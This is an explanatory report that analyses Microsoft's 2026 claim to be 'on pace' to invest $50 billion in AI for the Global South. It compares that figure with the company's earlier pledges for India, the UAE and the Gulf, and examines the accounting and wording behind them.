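# Microsoft's $50 billion for AI in the Global South: its earlier country pledges and its total capital spending

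## What Microsoft said in February 2026

Microsoft, one of the world's largest builders of data centers, said in India on 18 February 2026 that it was "on pace" to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade in bringing AI to the Global South. Reuters, in *Microsoft says it is on pace to invest $50 billion* (2026), explained this loose term as developing, emerging or lower-income countries, most of them in the southern hemisphere.

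By February 2026, Microsoft had already announced separate sums for India, the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. Each of these country pledges covers its own stated period and mix of spending. Microsoft did not say whether the $50 billion was the total of those pledges, money on top of them, or one year's spending carried forward to 2030, so its exact wording matters.

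Microsoft made the announcement at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a five-day meeting of heads of state, technology executives and policymakers. The summit was the fourth in a series, after Bletchley Park in Britain, Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South, as Nolan noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

### The post and its two amounts

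The figure comes from a blog post by two Microsoft executives: Brad Smith, the vice chair and president, and Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer. Smith and Crampton, in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, wrote that the company is "on pace to invest" the $50 billion "by the end of the decade", and they based the figure on a program with five parts:

- infrastructure, meaning data centers and internet access
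- technology and skills for schools and nonprofits
- AI that works in more languages and cultures
- local projects on needs such as food security
- measurement of how AI use spreads.

Smith and Crampton give annual amounts for only the first two parts, both from Microsoft's last completed fiscal year. They say the company invested more than $8 billion that year in datacenter infrastructure serving the Global South. It also put more than $2 billion into the programs for schools, nonprofits and skills, including grants, donated technology, training and discounts. Smith and Crampton do not make the calculation, but five years at that combined rate would come to $50 billion.

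Microsoft included internet access under infrastructure but gave no spending figure for it. The company had aimed to extend access to 250 million people in poorly served communities, including 100 million in Africa. Smith and Crampton reported that it had reached 117 million people in Africa through partnerships with companies such as Cassava Technologies and Mawingu that build local networks. They did not say how much of the cost Microsoft bears. The *AI diffusion* topic page on Microsoft's blog lists a 24 February post whose title begins "Celebrating 250 million", so the company seems to have counted the goal as met within a week of the announcement.

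Microsoft's stated reason for the spending is a gap in AI use between the Global North and South, which Smith and Crampton put at roughly two to one. The latest figures are for the second quarter of 2026, when 28.8% of working-age people in the North and 16.2% in the South used AI, a gap of 12.6 percentage points, as the Thai news agency InfoQuest reported in September 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the gap at 9.8 points in the first half of 2025. The report uses the company's own usage data, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population.

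### The accounting terms

When a company announces an investment in a country, it can mean capital expenditure alone or capital expenditure plus operating expenses and cost of goods sold. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets such as land, buildings, servers and chips. Operating expenses are running costs such as salaries, offices and sales. Cost of goods sold is the direct cost of delivering a service, which for a cloud company includes the power and upkeep of its data centers. For example, an imaginary data center that costs $1 billion to build and $100 million a year to run is a $1 billion investment over five years if the company counts only capex, and a $1.5 billion investment if it counts all three.

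Leases also complicate the narrow meaning, because Microsoft's headline capex figure includes finance leases, which are long leases that a company books like purchases. A building that Microsoft never bought can therefore count as capital spending. The Irish Times reported in July 2026 that Microsoft had signed $130 billion in data centre leases (*Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases*, 2026). How much of that counts as capex depends on how many of the contracts qualify as finance leases.

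Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June and is numbered by the year it ends. Fiscal year 2026 closed on 30 June 2026, as Hess noted in *Microsoft's AI buildout* (2026), so "our last fiscal year" in a February 2026 post means fiscal year 2025, or July 2024 to June 2025. The $8 billion and $2 billion figures cover a period that ended more than seven months before Smith and Crampton published them.

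Microsoft opened its fourth cloud region in India, in Hyderabad, in August 2026, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Boosts India's Digital Infrastructure With Fourth Cloud Region* (2026). A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that serves customers as a unit.

### What the wording leaves open

Smith and Crampton give a rough end date for the $50 billion but no start date. "The end of the decade" could mean December 2029, December 2030, or perhaps the close of fiscal year 2030; *Microsoft's $50B Plan to Close the Global AI Divide* (TechRepublic, 2026) says "by 2030". The missing start date matters more. If the count began in January 2026 and stops at the end of 2029, Microsoft would have to average $12.5 billion a year, clearly more than the roughly $10 billion it reported for fiscal year 2025. If it began in July 2024 and runs for six fiscal years, to June 2030, the average falls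 to about $8.3 billion. That is less than Microsoft was already spending, and it would have spent a fifth of the total before announcing it. Both calculations rest on assumed dates, and the post's wording is consistent with either.

Smith and Crampton give no list of countries. For the $8 billion, they name only India, Mexico and four regions: Africa, South America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. It is unclear whether rich states in these regions count, such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Those two had the highest rates of AI use in the world in early 2026, at 70.1% and 63.4%, on Microsoft's own ranking, so neither is obviously a victim of an AI divide. InfoQuest described the Global South of Microsoft's usage data as developing countries, usually with lower incomes, across most of Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia. The Emirates could be included or excluded under that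 description. Microsoft has pledged a large sum there, so including the country would change any total by billions of dollars.

The word "serving" is also ambiguous, because a data center can serve customers in the Global South from outside it. Smith and Crampton say the $8 billion includes new infrastructure in the countries and regions they name, so at least some of it is there, but they don't say what share. They also don't explain how they count a data center in, say, Mexico that also serves customers in the United States.

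Microsoft gave no breakdown of the $50 billion by country or by part of the program. In fiscal year 2025, about 80% of the money went to data centers. Microsoft did not commit in the post to keeping that proportion, and it gave no annual amount for three of the program's five parts.

"On pace" means that Microsoft will reach the $50 billion if its spending continues at its current rate or along its current rising path. Money already spent can count toward the total. Microsoft could slow down in 2028 without breaking a promise, though its forecast would have been poor. Elsewhere in the same post, Smith and Crampton use firmer verbs. They write that Microsoft "committed" to helping 20 million people earn AI credentials by 2028 and set a goal of giving 20 million people in India AI skills by 2030. They don't describe the $50 billion as a commitment or a goal. This may be an accident of drafting,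 but the plain reading is that Microsoft was describing where its spending was already heading.

### Smith's remarks at the summit

Smith also discussed the figure in New Delhi, where he tied it more closely to India than the post does. In December 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had announced $17.5 billion for India from 2026 to 2029. Smith told the summit that the Global South needs data centers, connectivity and electricity. He said this was why Nadella had announced the Indian money, which Smith rounded to $17 billion, and why Microsoft was on pace to spend $50 billion.

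The Deccan Herald, which carried these remarks, reported Smith as saying that the $50 billion includes the $17.5 billion for India. In the words it quoted, he gave the same motive for both sums but did not say that one contains the other. Inclusion is still much more likely, since India is in the Global South and the dates of its pledge fall before the end of the decade. If so, India alone accounts for 35% of the $50 billion. None of the $17.5 billion can be part of the $8 billion from fiscal year 2025, because that year closed six months before the Indian period began.

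On Thursday, a day after the announcement, Smith repeated that Microsoft was "on pace to spend" the money and added that India is "one of the largest" destinations for its investment. The news agency PTI reported the speech in *India among Microsoft's largest AI investment destinations*. Business Today (2026) reported the same remark, with "on track" instead of "on pace". India may receive more than a third of the total, so "one of the largest" seems an understatement unless another country comes close or Smith meant Microsoft's investments worldwide. It is unclear from the quotation which explanation is right.

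He said the $50 billion is "not nearly enough" (Hersey, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*, 2026). In the Thursday speech, he called for government funding and private capital alongside the technology companies' own money. He also wanted the summits to set clear goals and common measures, and to ask every year whether the world had made a year's worth of progress. Microsoft's $50 billion has no yearly milestones, so it would be hard to assess this way.

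### From "on pace" to "will invest"

Reuters used "on pace" in both its headline and its first sentence. Other newsrooms were less careful and often changed the wording within a single article. The Indian agency IANS used "to invest" in the headline of its report *AI Summit* and "on pace to invest" in the text. Outlook Business' *Microsoft to Invest $50 Bn to Bridge Global AI Divide* did the same and added a third version, "plans to invest", in the summary under the headline. TechRepublic used "on pace" in its opening sentence and "the commitment" in the next. The Deccan Herald reported that Microsoft "will invest" the money, a few lines above a quotation in which Smith says "on pace". Bizz Buzz, an Indian business site, went furthest and wrote of a $50 billion "commitment" that "will be deployed" through the five-part program, which suggests that the whole sum was already available.

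The shorter "to invest" suits headlines, but it can suggest that Microsoft is pledging $50 billion of new money from the day of the announcement. A reader who takes it that way will add the $17.5 billion for India and get $67.5 billion, though the $50 billion probably includes the India money. The same reader will expect all the spending to come after February 2026, whereas Microsoft's wording leaves room for spending from 2024 and 2025 to count. It is also hard to hold Microsoft to the figure, because the company gave only a rough end date, with no start date or list of what counts.

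### What was new that week

The post contains no new data center project and no new investment figure for any country. The new measures Microsoft announced that week were much smaller, and it gave no dollar amount for most of them.

The largest item by number of people is Elevate for Educators, a training scheme for two million teachers in India. It covers more than 200,000 schools, vocational institutes and colleges, and Microsoft will run it with India's national education and workforce training authorities. Smith and Crampton expect it to widen opportunities for eight million students but give no budget for it.

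In Kenya, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab will apply AI to satellite data to produce early information on food security, and it intends to extend the work across Sub-Saharan Africa. Its partners include the Kenyan government, the research consortium NASA Harvest and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. This project has no published price either.

The only new item with a dollar figure is LINGUA Africa, a $5.5 million open call for language data and AI models in African languages. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and the Gates Foundation lead it with support from the British government, so Microsoft's own share may well be smaller than the full amount. The full amount is about 0.011% of $50 billion.

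## India: $3 billion, then $17.5 billion

Microsoft made its largest country pledge to India in two steps, promising $3 billion in January 2025 and another $17.5 billion eleven months later. At the New Delhi summit, Smith linked the second sum to the $50 billion, so it matters what that money is for and how much of it would count as capital spending.

### The two pledges and their overlap

Microsoft announced the first pledge, $3 billion over two years, on 7 January 2025, during a visit to India by Nadella. The money was for cloud and AI infrastructure, including new data centers, and for training people in digital and AI skills, according to NextBillion's *Microsoft Announces US $3 Billion Investment Over Two Years in India* (2025). The Star's *Microsoft to invest 3 bln USD in AI, cloud services in India* (2025) described the purpose more narrowly, as computing for India's AI startups and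 researchers. Microsoft also agreed to work with SaaSBoomi, a startup community, to attract $1.5 billion in venture capital to Indian startups. This is not counted in Microsoft's total because it would come from venture investors.

Microsoft announced the second pledge on 9 December 2025, after Nadella met India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. The company called the $17.5 billion its largest investment in Asia and said it would spend the money over calendar years 2026 to 2029. It said this was "on top of" the $3 billion, which it was on track to finish spending by the end of 2026. In August 2026 Puneet Chandok, Microsoft's president for India and South Asia, referred to the two pledges together as a "$20.5 billion investment commitment" (Microsoft, 2026).

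Both pledges cover 2026, so a jump in spending that year would not by itself mean that Microsoft had raised its commitment. If Microsoft spent each sum in equal yearly amounts, India would receive $1.5 billion in 2025, almost $5.9 billion in 2026 and about $4.4 billion in each of the next three years. Actual spending will be less even, because construction and chip purchases come in bursts.

The overlap also makes it hard to check either pledge separately. For example, before the new cloud region in Hyderabad opened, Microsoft described it on the blog of Azure, its cloud-computing arm, as part of the $3 billion investment. In the December announcement, the company described the same region as central to its infrastructure work under the $17.5 billion. Microsoft may be funding the region from both pledges, which would be consistent with a $20.5 billion total as long as it counts each dollar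 once, but anyone who lists the projects under each pledge will list Hyderabad twice.

The plan for Hyderabad is older than either pledge. Microsoft gave notice of the region, officially named India South Central, in *In development* (28 March 2022). By then the company had already described it as its largest in India, as ITPro's *Microsoft to set up largest India data centre region in Hyderabad* reported. At least part of the January 2025 pledge therefore went to a project that Microsoft had announced almost three years earlier.

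### What the $17.5 billion is for

Microsoft said in December that the money would go to cloud and AI infrastructure, skilling, and "ongoing operations". The first two were also in the January pledge, which Nadella described as "investments in infrastructure and skilling" in a statement on Microsoft's *Satya Nadella's India Visit 2025* (2025). The spending on ongoing operations is new and could be large.

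Microsoft links the investment to its workforce of more than 22,000 people in Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Pune, Gurugram, Noida and other cities. Some run data centers, or handle sales and support for Indian customers. Others develop products that Microsoft sells worldwide, such as Azure AI Search and Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents. If the investment includes their pay, some of it funds work on products for customers outside India.

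The more natural reading seems to be that Microsoft counts existing salaries, because it wrote that the spending "includes our workforce" without limiting the phrase to new employees. But it also wrote that it would use the money "to continue to scale" its infrastructure, skilling and operations, which could mean that it counts only growth, such as new hires and new offices.

When Nadella announced the pledge on X, he wrote that the $17.5 billion would help build "infrastructure, skills, and sovereign capabilities", without mentioning operations (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Among later news reports, PTI's *Microsoft Launches Cloud Region in Hyderabad* (2026) described the whole $20.5 billion as a commitment to digital and AI infrastructure, so readers could easily assume it was all for data centers. Prokerala's *Microsoft launches 4th cloud region in India* also included skilling and "operational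 expansion".

On the same day, Microsoft said it would add AI features to e-Shram, an Indian government platform that connects informal workers with welfare schemes, and to the National Career Service, a public job-matching service. It also introduced "sovereign" cloud services in India for customers that need tighter control over where and how their data is handled. Microsoft did not give a price for any of these or say whether the $17.5 billion covers them.

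### The missing split

Neither the December announcement nor the August 2026 one divides the money between infrastructure, skilling and operations, so salaries could make up a large share of it. If Microsoft counts its whole Indian payroll and an average employee costs $50,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the payroll would come to $1.1 billion a year. Over four years that would be $4.4 billion, a quarter of the pledge. At $100,000 per employee, it would be half.

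The accounts of Microsoft's Indian companies don't settle the matter. One of these companies, Microsoft Corporation (India) Private Limited, had employee costs of Rs 1,567.9 crore (about 15.7 billion rupees, or roughly $177 million) in the year to March 2025, according to Rediff's *Microsoft India Profit Up 39% in FY25, Reaches Rs 1,245 Cr*. Spread over 22,000 people, that would be only about $8,000 each, which is implausibly low for a workforce with so many software engineers. Most of the 22,000 probably work for other Microsoft companies. Microsoft lists separate Indian entities for research and development and for global services.

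Storyboard18's *Microsoft India revenue jumps 27 percent in FY25* gives a lower figure for salaries, Rs 1,142 crore or $129 million, perhaps because it leaves out other staff costs. It also reports depreciation of Rs 2,398 crore, or $271 million. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years a company uses it, and normally starts when the asset enters service. The figure is therefore a poor measure of construction spending in Hyderabad, where the new region was still more than a year from opening.

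The largest expense in the accounts is a royalty of Rs 20,294 crore, almost three-quarters of the total. The Indian company presumably pays this to its parent for the right to sell Microsoft's products, so it would be odd to call it investment in India. The company's revenue for the year was Rs 29,303 crore, about $3.3 billion, which is less than Microsoft has pledged to spend per year in India.

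Without a split, the $17.5 billion cannot be compared directly with Microsoft's capital expenditure. Salaries, training programs and some data center costs mostly fall outside capex. Microsoft has signed long-term agreements in India linked to more than 1,000 megawatts of new solar, wind and hybrid power projects, of which over 630 megawatts are already operating. Electricity bought under such contracts is normally a cost of goods sold, though it could reasonably count as "ongoing operations" in India. Microsoft has also not said whether the India pledge includes finance leases.

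### India beside the whole Global South

The $17.5 billion averages about $4.4 billion a year over four years. The only comparable figure for the Global South as a whole is the "more than $8 billion" that Smith and Crampton reported for data center infrastructure in fiscal year 2025. India's yearly average is about 55% of $8 billion.

This percentage is not India's share of the spending, because the two figures cover different years and the $8 billion excludes payroll and training. If payroll is $50,000 per employee, removing it from the India pledge would leave about $3.3 billion a year, or 41% of the $8 billion. At $100,000 per employee, it would leave about $2.2 billion, or 27%. Those amounts still include training, so the infrastructure figures would be a little lower.

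The same problem affects the comparison between the two India pledges. Microsoft's yearly average rises from $1.5 billion under the first to about $4.4 billion under the second, nearly three times as much, but some of the increase may come from a change in what the company counts. If the payroll accounts for $1.1 billion a year, spending on infrastructure and skills training would slightly more than double.

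Even the low estimates give India a large part of the total. If Microsoft's data center spending in the Global South had stayed at $8 billion a year and the whole India average went to data centers, only about $3.6 billion would remain for all the other countries. The total has probably grown. Smith and Crampton wrote that the company had "steadily increased" its infrastructure investment across the Global South, and Microsoft needs that growth to expand quickly in India without cutting back elsewhere.

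### The Hyderabad region

Construction in Hyderabad is the clearest evidence so far that Microsoft is spending the money it pledged to India on data centers. In October 2025 the company was building three data centers in greater Hyderabad and expected the work to take about 22.4 million hours and employ more than 5,490 people at its peak (Microsoft, 2025). Two months later it promised to open the Hyderabad cloud region in mid-2026.

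Chandok repeated in May 2026 that the project was on schedule. He told Soni and G (2026), in *Microsoft's biggest India data center on track to go live in mid-2026*, that it would be Microsoft's biggest data center in India, but he did not disclose its exact capacity. Microsoft made the region generally available on 6 August. The Next Web's *Microsoft brings its fourth Indian cloud region online in Hyderabad* (2026) called this on schedule, which is fair because "mid-2026" can include early August and any delay was a matter of weeks.

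Two events in September concerned the same cloud region that opened in August, although news reports could make them look like further openings. Microsoft held a formal launch on 21 September, which PTI distinguished from the August opening. On 24 September D. Sridhar Babu, the IT minister of Telangana, the state around Hyderabad, inaugurated the site at Chandanvelly. Rediff's *Microsoft Unveils Fourth Cloud Region In India, Bolstering Telangana's Tech Ambitions* (2026) reported that Babu spoke there of about $30 billion in potential investment in AI and digital infrastructure. That figure is for the whole state and is not a new Microsoft pledge.

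The Hyderabad region has three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers with their own power and cooling, so a failure in one does not have to stop the others. Its air-cooled chillers use no water for cooling. Customers can run only "eligible" Microsoft services there for now, and Microsoft will add others over time. HDFC Bank, an early customer, is using Hyderabad for disaster recovery, as a backup to the older region in Pune.

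Microsoft has said the region is roughly twice the size of Eden Gardens, the cricket stadium in Kolkata. Physical size is a poor measure of investment, because the cost of an AI data center depends heavily on its chips and power supply. The August announcement gives neither the region's capacity in megawatts nor its cost.

The Next Web called Hyderabad the first concrete delivery against the $17.5 billion. It was the first new region to open after the pledge, but much of the money probably came from elsewhere, because the region opened seven months into a four-year spending period, after years of planning and construction. Microsoft probably paid for most of the buildings before January 2026, from the $3 billion or from earlier budgets. It could have bought many of the servers and chips later, and it can keep adding more. Most of the infrastructure that the $17.5 billion is meant to buy must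 therefore be beyond the part of Hyderabad that opened in August.

Some of this capacity in India may also serve customers in other countries. Chandok said Microsoft had designated Hyderabad as a strategic hub for Asia and the Global South, according to Business Standard's *India set for major data centre push in 5-6 years* (2026).

### The older regions and the current schedule

Microsoft also promised in December 2025 to keep expanding its three existing regions in India, which it opened in September 2015. The announcement placed them in Chennai, Hyderabad and Pune. This looks like a mistake, because the Hyderabad region had not yet opened, and in August 2026 the company listed the older three as Pune, Chennai and Mumbai. Microsoft also operates two data centers with Jio, Indian billionaire Mukesh Ambani's company (Reuters, *Microsoft Unveils Its Biggest India Data Center Hub Amid AI Boom*,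 2026).

Progress on the expansion is much harder to judge than progress in Hyderabad because Microsoft set no amount, capacity target or completion date for it. In September 2026 Chandok said the company's regions across India were "now AI-enabled", with suitable hardware and cooling, according to Business Standard. This suggests that Microsoft has upgraded the older sites, but he did not say how much capacity it had added or what the work had cost.

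The amount and schedule had not changed by late September 2026. Open Magazine's *Satya Nadella Backs India's AI Potential* (2026) covered a speech in which Nadella reaffirmed Microsoft's commitment to India, and gave the pledge as $17.5 billion over 2026 to 2029. PTI repeated the $20.5 billion total a few days later. The first deadline is the end of December 2026, when Microsoft is due to have spent the original $3 billion. In its August announcement, Microsoft did not report how much it had spent so far under either pledge.

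## The United Arab Emirates and the Gulf

In November 2025 Microsoft wrote on its blog that it would invest $15.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) between 2023 and 2029. It gave an amount for each type of spending, which it has not done for its pledge to India. It also complained of a "rhetorical race to announce ever larger, sky-high numbers" among technology companies and promised to be open about the details. Three months later it announced the $50 billion for the Global South without a breakdown by country.

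### The $15.2 billion, item by item

The pledge covers just over $7.3 billion for 2023 to 2025, including the purchase of shares in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It also covers more than $7.9 billion for 2026 to 2029, with no share purchase listed. Microsoft published the dollar amounts in the table, often with "more than" or "almost", and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 to 2029 | Whole period |
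|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in G42 | $1.5 billion | none listed | $1.5 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $4.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Operating expenses and cost of goods sold | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Total | $7.3 billion | $7.9 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Capex share of total | 63% | 70% | 66% |

About a third of the $15.2 billion "investment" is therefore not capital expenditure, so counting all of it as data center costs would overstate Microsoft's capital spending in the UAE by half.

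Microsoft had also already spent 48% of the headline UAE figure when it made the $50 billion statement in February 2026. If the $50 billion counts only spending from January 2026, at most $7.9 billion of it can be for the UAE. If the count began in July 2024, it also includes some of the earlier data center money. The G42 share purchase probably falls outside either count, because Microsoft announced it in April 2024.

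The UAE post may also clarify the end date, because in it Microsoft refers to "the end of this decade, in 2029". If Smith and Crampton meant the same thing three months later, Microsoft has to spend the $50 billion by December 2029, a year earlier than many readers of "by 2030" would assume.

Excluding the purchase of G42 shares, capital spending falls from 79% of the total in the first period to 70% in the second, while running costs double. This is what one would expect as a company finishes data centers and starts paying to operate them. The capex percentage seems to rise only because the first total includes the G42 purchase.

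Microsoft's average yearly spending in the UAE hardly changes. Excluding the G42 shares, it spent about $1.9 billion a year from 2023 to 2025 and plans to spend about $2 billion a year from 2026 to 2029. Average capex falls from roughly $1.5 billion a year to $1.4 billion. The averages don't show how spending changed within each period, and it may have been well above the 2023 level in 2025. Still, the second half of the pledge looks like a continuation of Microsoft's earlier spending in the UAE, whereas in India the yearly average nearly triples.

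Salaries are probably only a minor part of the running costs. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE. Even at a generous $200,000 each, they would cost about $200 million a year, a third of the roughly $600 million Microsoft plans to spend annually on operating expenses and cost of goods sold. Much of the rest presumably pays for electricity, upkeep and rented capacity.

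This gives a rough guide to the missing split for India. If capex made up the same 70% of the $17.5 billion Indian pledge for 2026 to 2029, it would be about $12.2 billion. The true share may well be lower, because Microsoft appears to count staff pay in the pledge, and it has about 22 times as many people in India as in the UAE for a pledge only a little over twice the size.

### The stake in G42

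G42, which Microsoft describes as the UAE's "sovereign AI company", sells AI and computing services to governments and businesses. Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that Smith would join its board.

Buying shares in G42 differs from building a data center because Microsoft could later sell the shares, and G42's management decides how to use any money the company receives. The partnership is meant to serve customers across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, and G42 is Microsoft's partner in a planned data center project in Kenya. Some of the $1.5 billion could therefore pay for work outside the UAE, even though Microsoft described the whole $15.2 billion as "money we're spending in the UAE".

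G42 is also a Microsoft customer. Under the 2024 agreement, it is moving its data platform and other important systems to Azure, so some of its spending returns to Microsoft as revenue.

G42 also supplies Microsoft with data center capacity. In November 2025 the two companies announced a 200-megawatt expansion in the UAE, to be delivered by G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers. LexisNexis' *Microsoft, G42 announce 200 MW data centre capacity expansion in the UAE* described the expansion as part of the $15 billion commitment and said the first capacity should come online before the end of 2026. The companies gave no further detail. If Microsoft rents the capacity, the lease terms will determine whether the cost counts as capital spending or as a running cost.

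In the 2024 announcement, Microsoft and G42 also said they would support the creation of a $1 billion fund for developers in the UAE and the wider region. Adding the fund to the $15.2 billion would be a mistake, because Microsoft did not list it among the items in that total and did not say how much of the $1 billion would be its own money.

### The export licenses

These data centers run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and operate AI models. Microsoft needs export licenses from the US Commerce Department to ship advanced Nvidia GPUs to the UAE.

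Licenses from the Biden years allowed Microsoft to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400. That brings the total to 81,900, almost four times the amount under the earlier licenses.

These numbers measure computing power in equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The first group was a mixture of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s, and the second consists of GB300s, which are much more powerful still. The number of physical chips is therefore smaller than 81,900, perhaps far smaller, but Microsoft did not publish it.

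The timing suggests that much of the spending depends on the licenses. Microsoft published its plan for 2026 to 2029 in early November 2025, soon after the September approval. Capital Brief's *Microsoft commits to spend USD8b on cloud, chips, in UAE* reported that the company would send Nvidia's latest chips to the country for the first time and was trying to ease a shortage of computing capacity there. Without the new licenses, Microsoft could have put up buildings but not filled them with GB300s, and chips are a large part of the cost of an AI data center.

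Microsoft had to meet cybersecurity and national security conditions to win approval. It had already signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement with G42 in 2024. Despite its title, this is a binding contract between the two companies. It commits them to meet or exceed US standards on physical security, technology transfer, data protection and customer identity checks. The companies consulted the US and UAE governments while developing it, and Microsoft also consulted members of both parties in Congress.

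The licenses make the UAE pledge less certain than Microsoft's wording implies. The company wrote that it "will spend" the $7.9 billion, which is firmer than "on pace", but it did not say whether the chips approved so far are enough for the whole plan to 2029. If it needs more and the US government refuses to license them, Microsoft could delay the spending or move it to another country.

### Whether the UAE belongs in the Global South

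One argument for leaving the UAE out is that Microsoft's reason for the $50 billion was the gap in AI use, and the UAE is rich and already led the company's ranking of AI use in November 2025. At that time, 59.4% of people there used generative AI, and Singapore was the only other country above 50%. The UAE's rate in early 2026 was more than four times the average that Microsoft later reported for the Global South. Microsoft wrote that its difficulty in the UAE was keeping up with demand.

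Planned spending per person is also far higher in the UAE than in the rest of the program. The UAE has roughly 11 million people, so $7.9 billion is about $700 per person. The Indian pledge for the same four years is about $12 per person. If the program is meant to narrow a gap in access, it is hard to see why a dollar spent on Emirati users should count the same as a dollar spent in the Indian state of Bihar.

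However, Smith and Crampton named the Middle East among the regions that the $8 billion served. Microsoft has also long presented the UAE as a base for reaching poorer countries. In 2024 it said the G42 partnership would bring data centers with short response times to emerging markets. Its AI for Good Lab in Abu Dhabi has worked with researchers on language models for languages spoken in Malawi, Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Microsoft and G42 also helped found a body in Abu Dhabi that promotes responsible AI across the Global South.

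Smith made a similar argument in July 2025, when he said that American projects with the UAE could help bring technology to other parts of the world (Combs, 2025, *Microsoft’s president says UAE AI partnership will advance Middle East prosperity*). But when he spoke of advancing economic development in the Middle East, he named the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. All three are wealthy, which suggests that he does not use the word "development" only for poor countries.

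The locations of Microsoft's Middle Eastern data centers suggest that the $50 billion includes some spending in rich countries. *К 2030 году Microsoft инвестирует в страны Персидского залива $10 млрд* (Авдеев, 2026) lists the company's cloud regions there as the UAE, Qatar and Israel, with Saudi Arabia due to open in 2026 and Kuwait planned. All five are high-income countries. If Microsoft left out all data centers in rich countries, it would have almost no infrastructure in the Middle East to count, and Smith and Crampton would have had little reason to name the region.

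It therefore seems more likely than not that the $50 billion includes at least some of the UAE money, but the amount is unclear. Microsoft could count the full cost of its Emirati data centers or only the portion that customers in poorer countries use, and it has not said what that portion is. The GPUs in particular seem to be mainly for local use, since Microsoft wrote that they "support the UAE's people and institutions".

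Including the UAE would also explain a noticeable part of the $8 billion. If Microsoft spread its $4.6 billion of capital spending there evenly over 2023 to 2025, about $1.5 billion fell in fiscal year 2025, which would be almost a fifth of the total.

### The September 2026 plan for the Gulf

The US-Israeli war on Iran began ten days after Microsoft announced the $50 billion. Attacks during the war hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Авдеев wrote in September that the Bahrain site appeared to be out of action for a long time, since Amazon had said it could not restore access.

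Microsoft responded with a larger figure. On 23 September 2026, Smith told Reuters that the company planned to invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait between then and 2030. He said Microsoft was "sustaining all the investments we planned to make before this conflict started" and "in fact adding to them". Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026) carried the interview. Smith declined to divide the money by country or project, partly for security reasons. This is a stronger justification than Microsoft has for most of its other missing breakdowns, because a list of projects in a war zone could help an attacker.

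TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) described the $10 billion as capital and operating expenditure through 2030, so the figure defines investment broadly, as the UAE pledge does. If capital expenditure makes up 70% of the total, as in the UAE plan for 2026 to 2029, it would come to about $7 billion. The plan probably includes no large share purchases. Smith said Microsoft was working with two state-backed AI companies, Humain in Saudi Arabia and Qai in Qatar, but did not intend to put capital into either.

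Microsoft also plans to spend more than $400 million on undersea and overland cables across the Middle East by 2030. Авдеев treated this as an addition to the $10 billion effort, while Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, described the cables and the data centers as parts of it. The difference matters little because the cable spending is only about 4% of the total.

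Some of the spending will go toward keeping services running during an attack. Microsoft is helping Gulf governments protect critical data and prepare for disruption, and the new cables would give them backup connections. This work is valuable to the region, but backup connections do less per dollar to increase AI use than new computing capacity does.

Warner called the plan a vote of confidence in the Gulf's technology ambitions, but said it was "a drop in the bucket" compared with global AI spending. How much confidence the plan shows depends on how much of the $10 billion is new.

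### Whether the $10 billion contains the UAE's $7.9 billion

TMTPost's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设*, a short Chinese news item from 24 September, is the one source that directly states that the $10 billion includes the $7.9 billion Microsoft had announced for the UAE the year before. It did not quote Microsoft on this. Авдеев mentioned both figures in one article without saying how they relate.

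Smith's words fit the Chinese report. He said the regional plan reflected Microsoft's "ongoing build-out" and spoke of sustaining existing plans and adding to them. The UAE pledge was by far the largest existing plan Microsoft had published for these countries, and it covers the same kinds of spending over nearly the same years. Microsoft named the UAE first when it announced the regional total, so it would be odd for that total to exclude the money already promised there.

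If the $10 billion includes all of the $7.9 billion, about $2.1 billion remains for Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and any additions in the UAE. That is roughly $500 million a year over four years.

That remainder could be larger or smaller depending on the dates. Smith counted from September 2026, by which time Microsoft would have spent about $1.4 billion of the UAE pledge if it was spending evenly. Subtracting only the unspent $6.5 billion leaves $3.5 billion for everything else. But if the regional plan runs to December 2030, it covers a year that the UAE pledge does not, and another year of spending in the UAE at the same rate would reduce the $3.5 billion by about $2 billion.

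If the Chinese report is wrong, the two sums would have to be added, and Microsoft's planned Gulf spending from 2026 would be about $17.9 billion instead of a little over $10 billion. The difference is about 16% of the $50 billion. The lower figure is safer to use because it is based on the only explicit statement and on the more natural reading of Smith's remarks. Adding the sums without evidence would risk counting the same Emirati data centers twice.

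### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait

Saudi Arabia is the closest of the three to a major opening. Microsoft had already reported that it had finished building three sites there and that the cloud region, Saudi Arabia East, would be available in 2026. Авдеев dated the end of construction to 2024. Microsoft (2026) confirmed in February that customers would be able to run their work in the region from the fourth quarter of 2026. This must mean the calendar quarter, October to December, since the fourth quarter of Microsoft's fiscal year 2026 ended in June and the region had not opened by late September.

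Smith called the project a "long-term investment in Saudi Arabia" but gave no dollar amount. Because the buildings were finished so early, most of their cost cannot belong to the September 2026 plan. The remaining costs are for running the region and adding servers and chips, which could help explain how Microsoft might fit three more countries into a few billion dollars.

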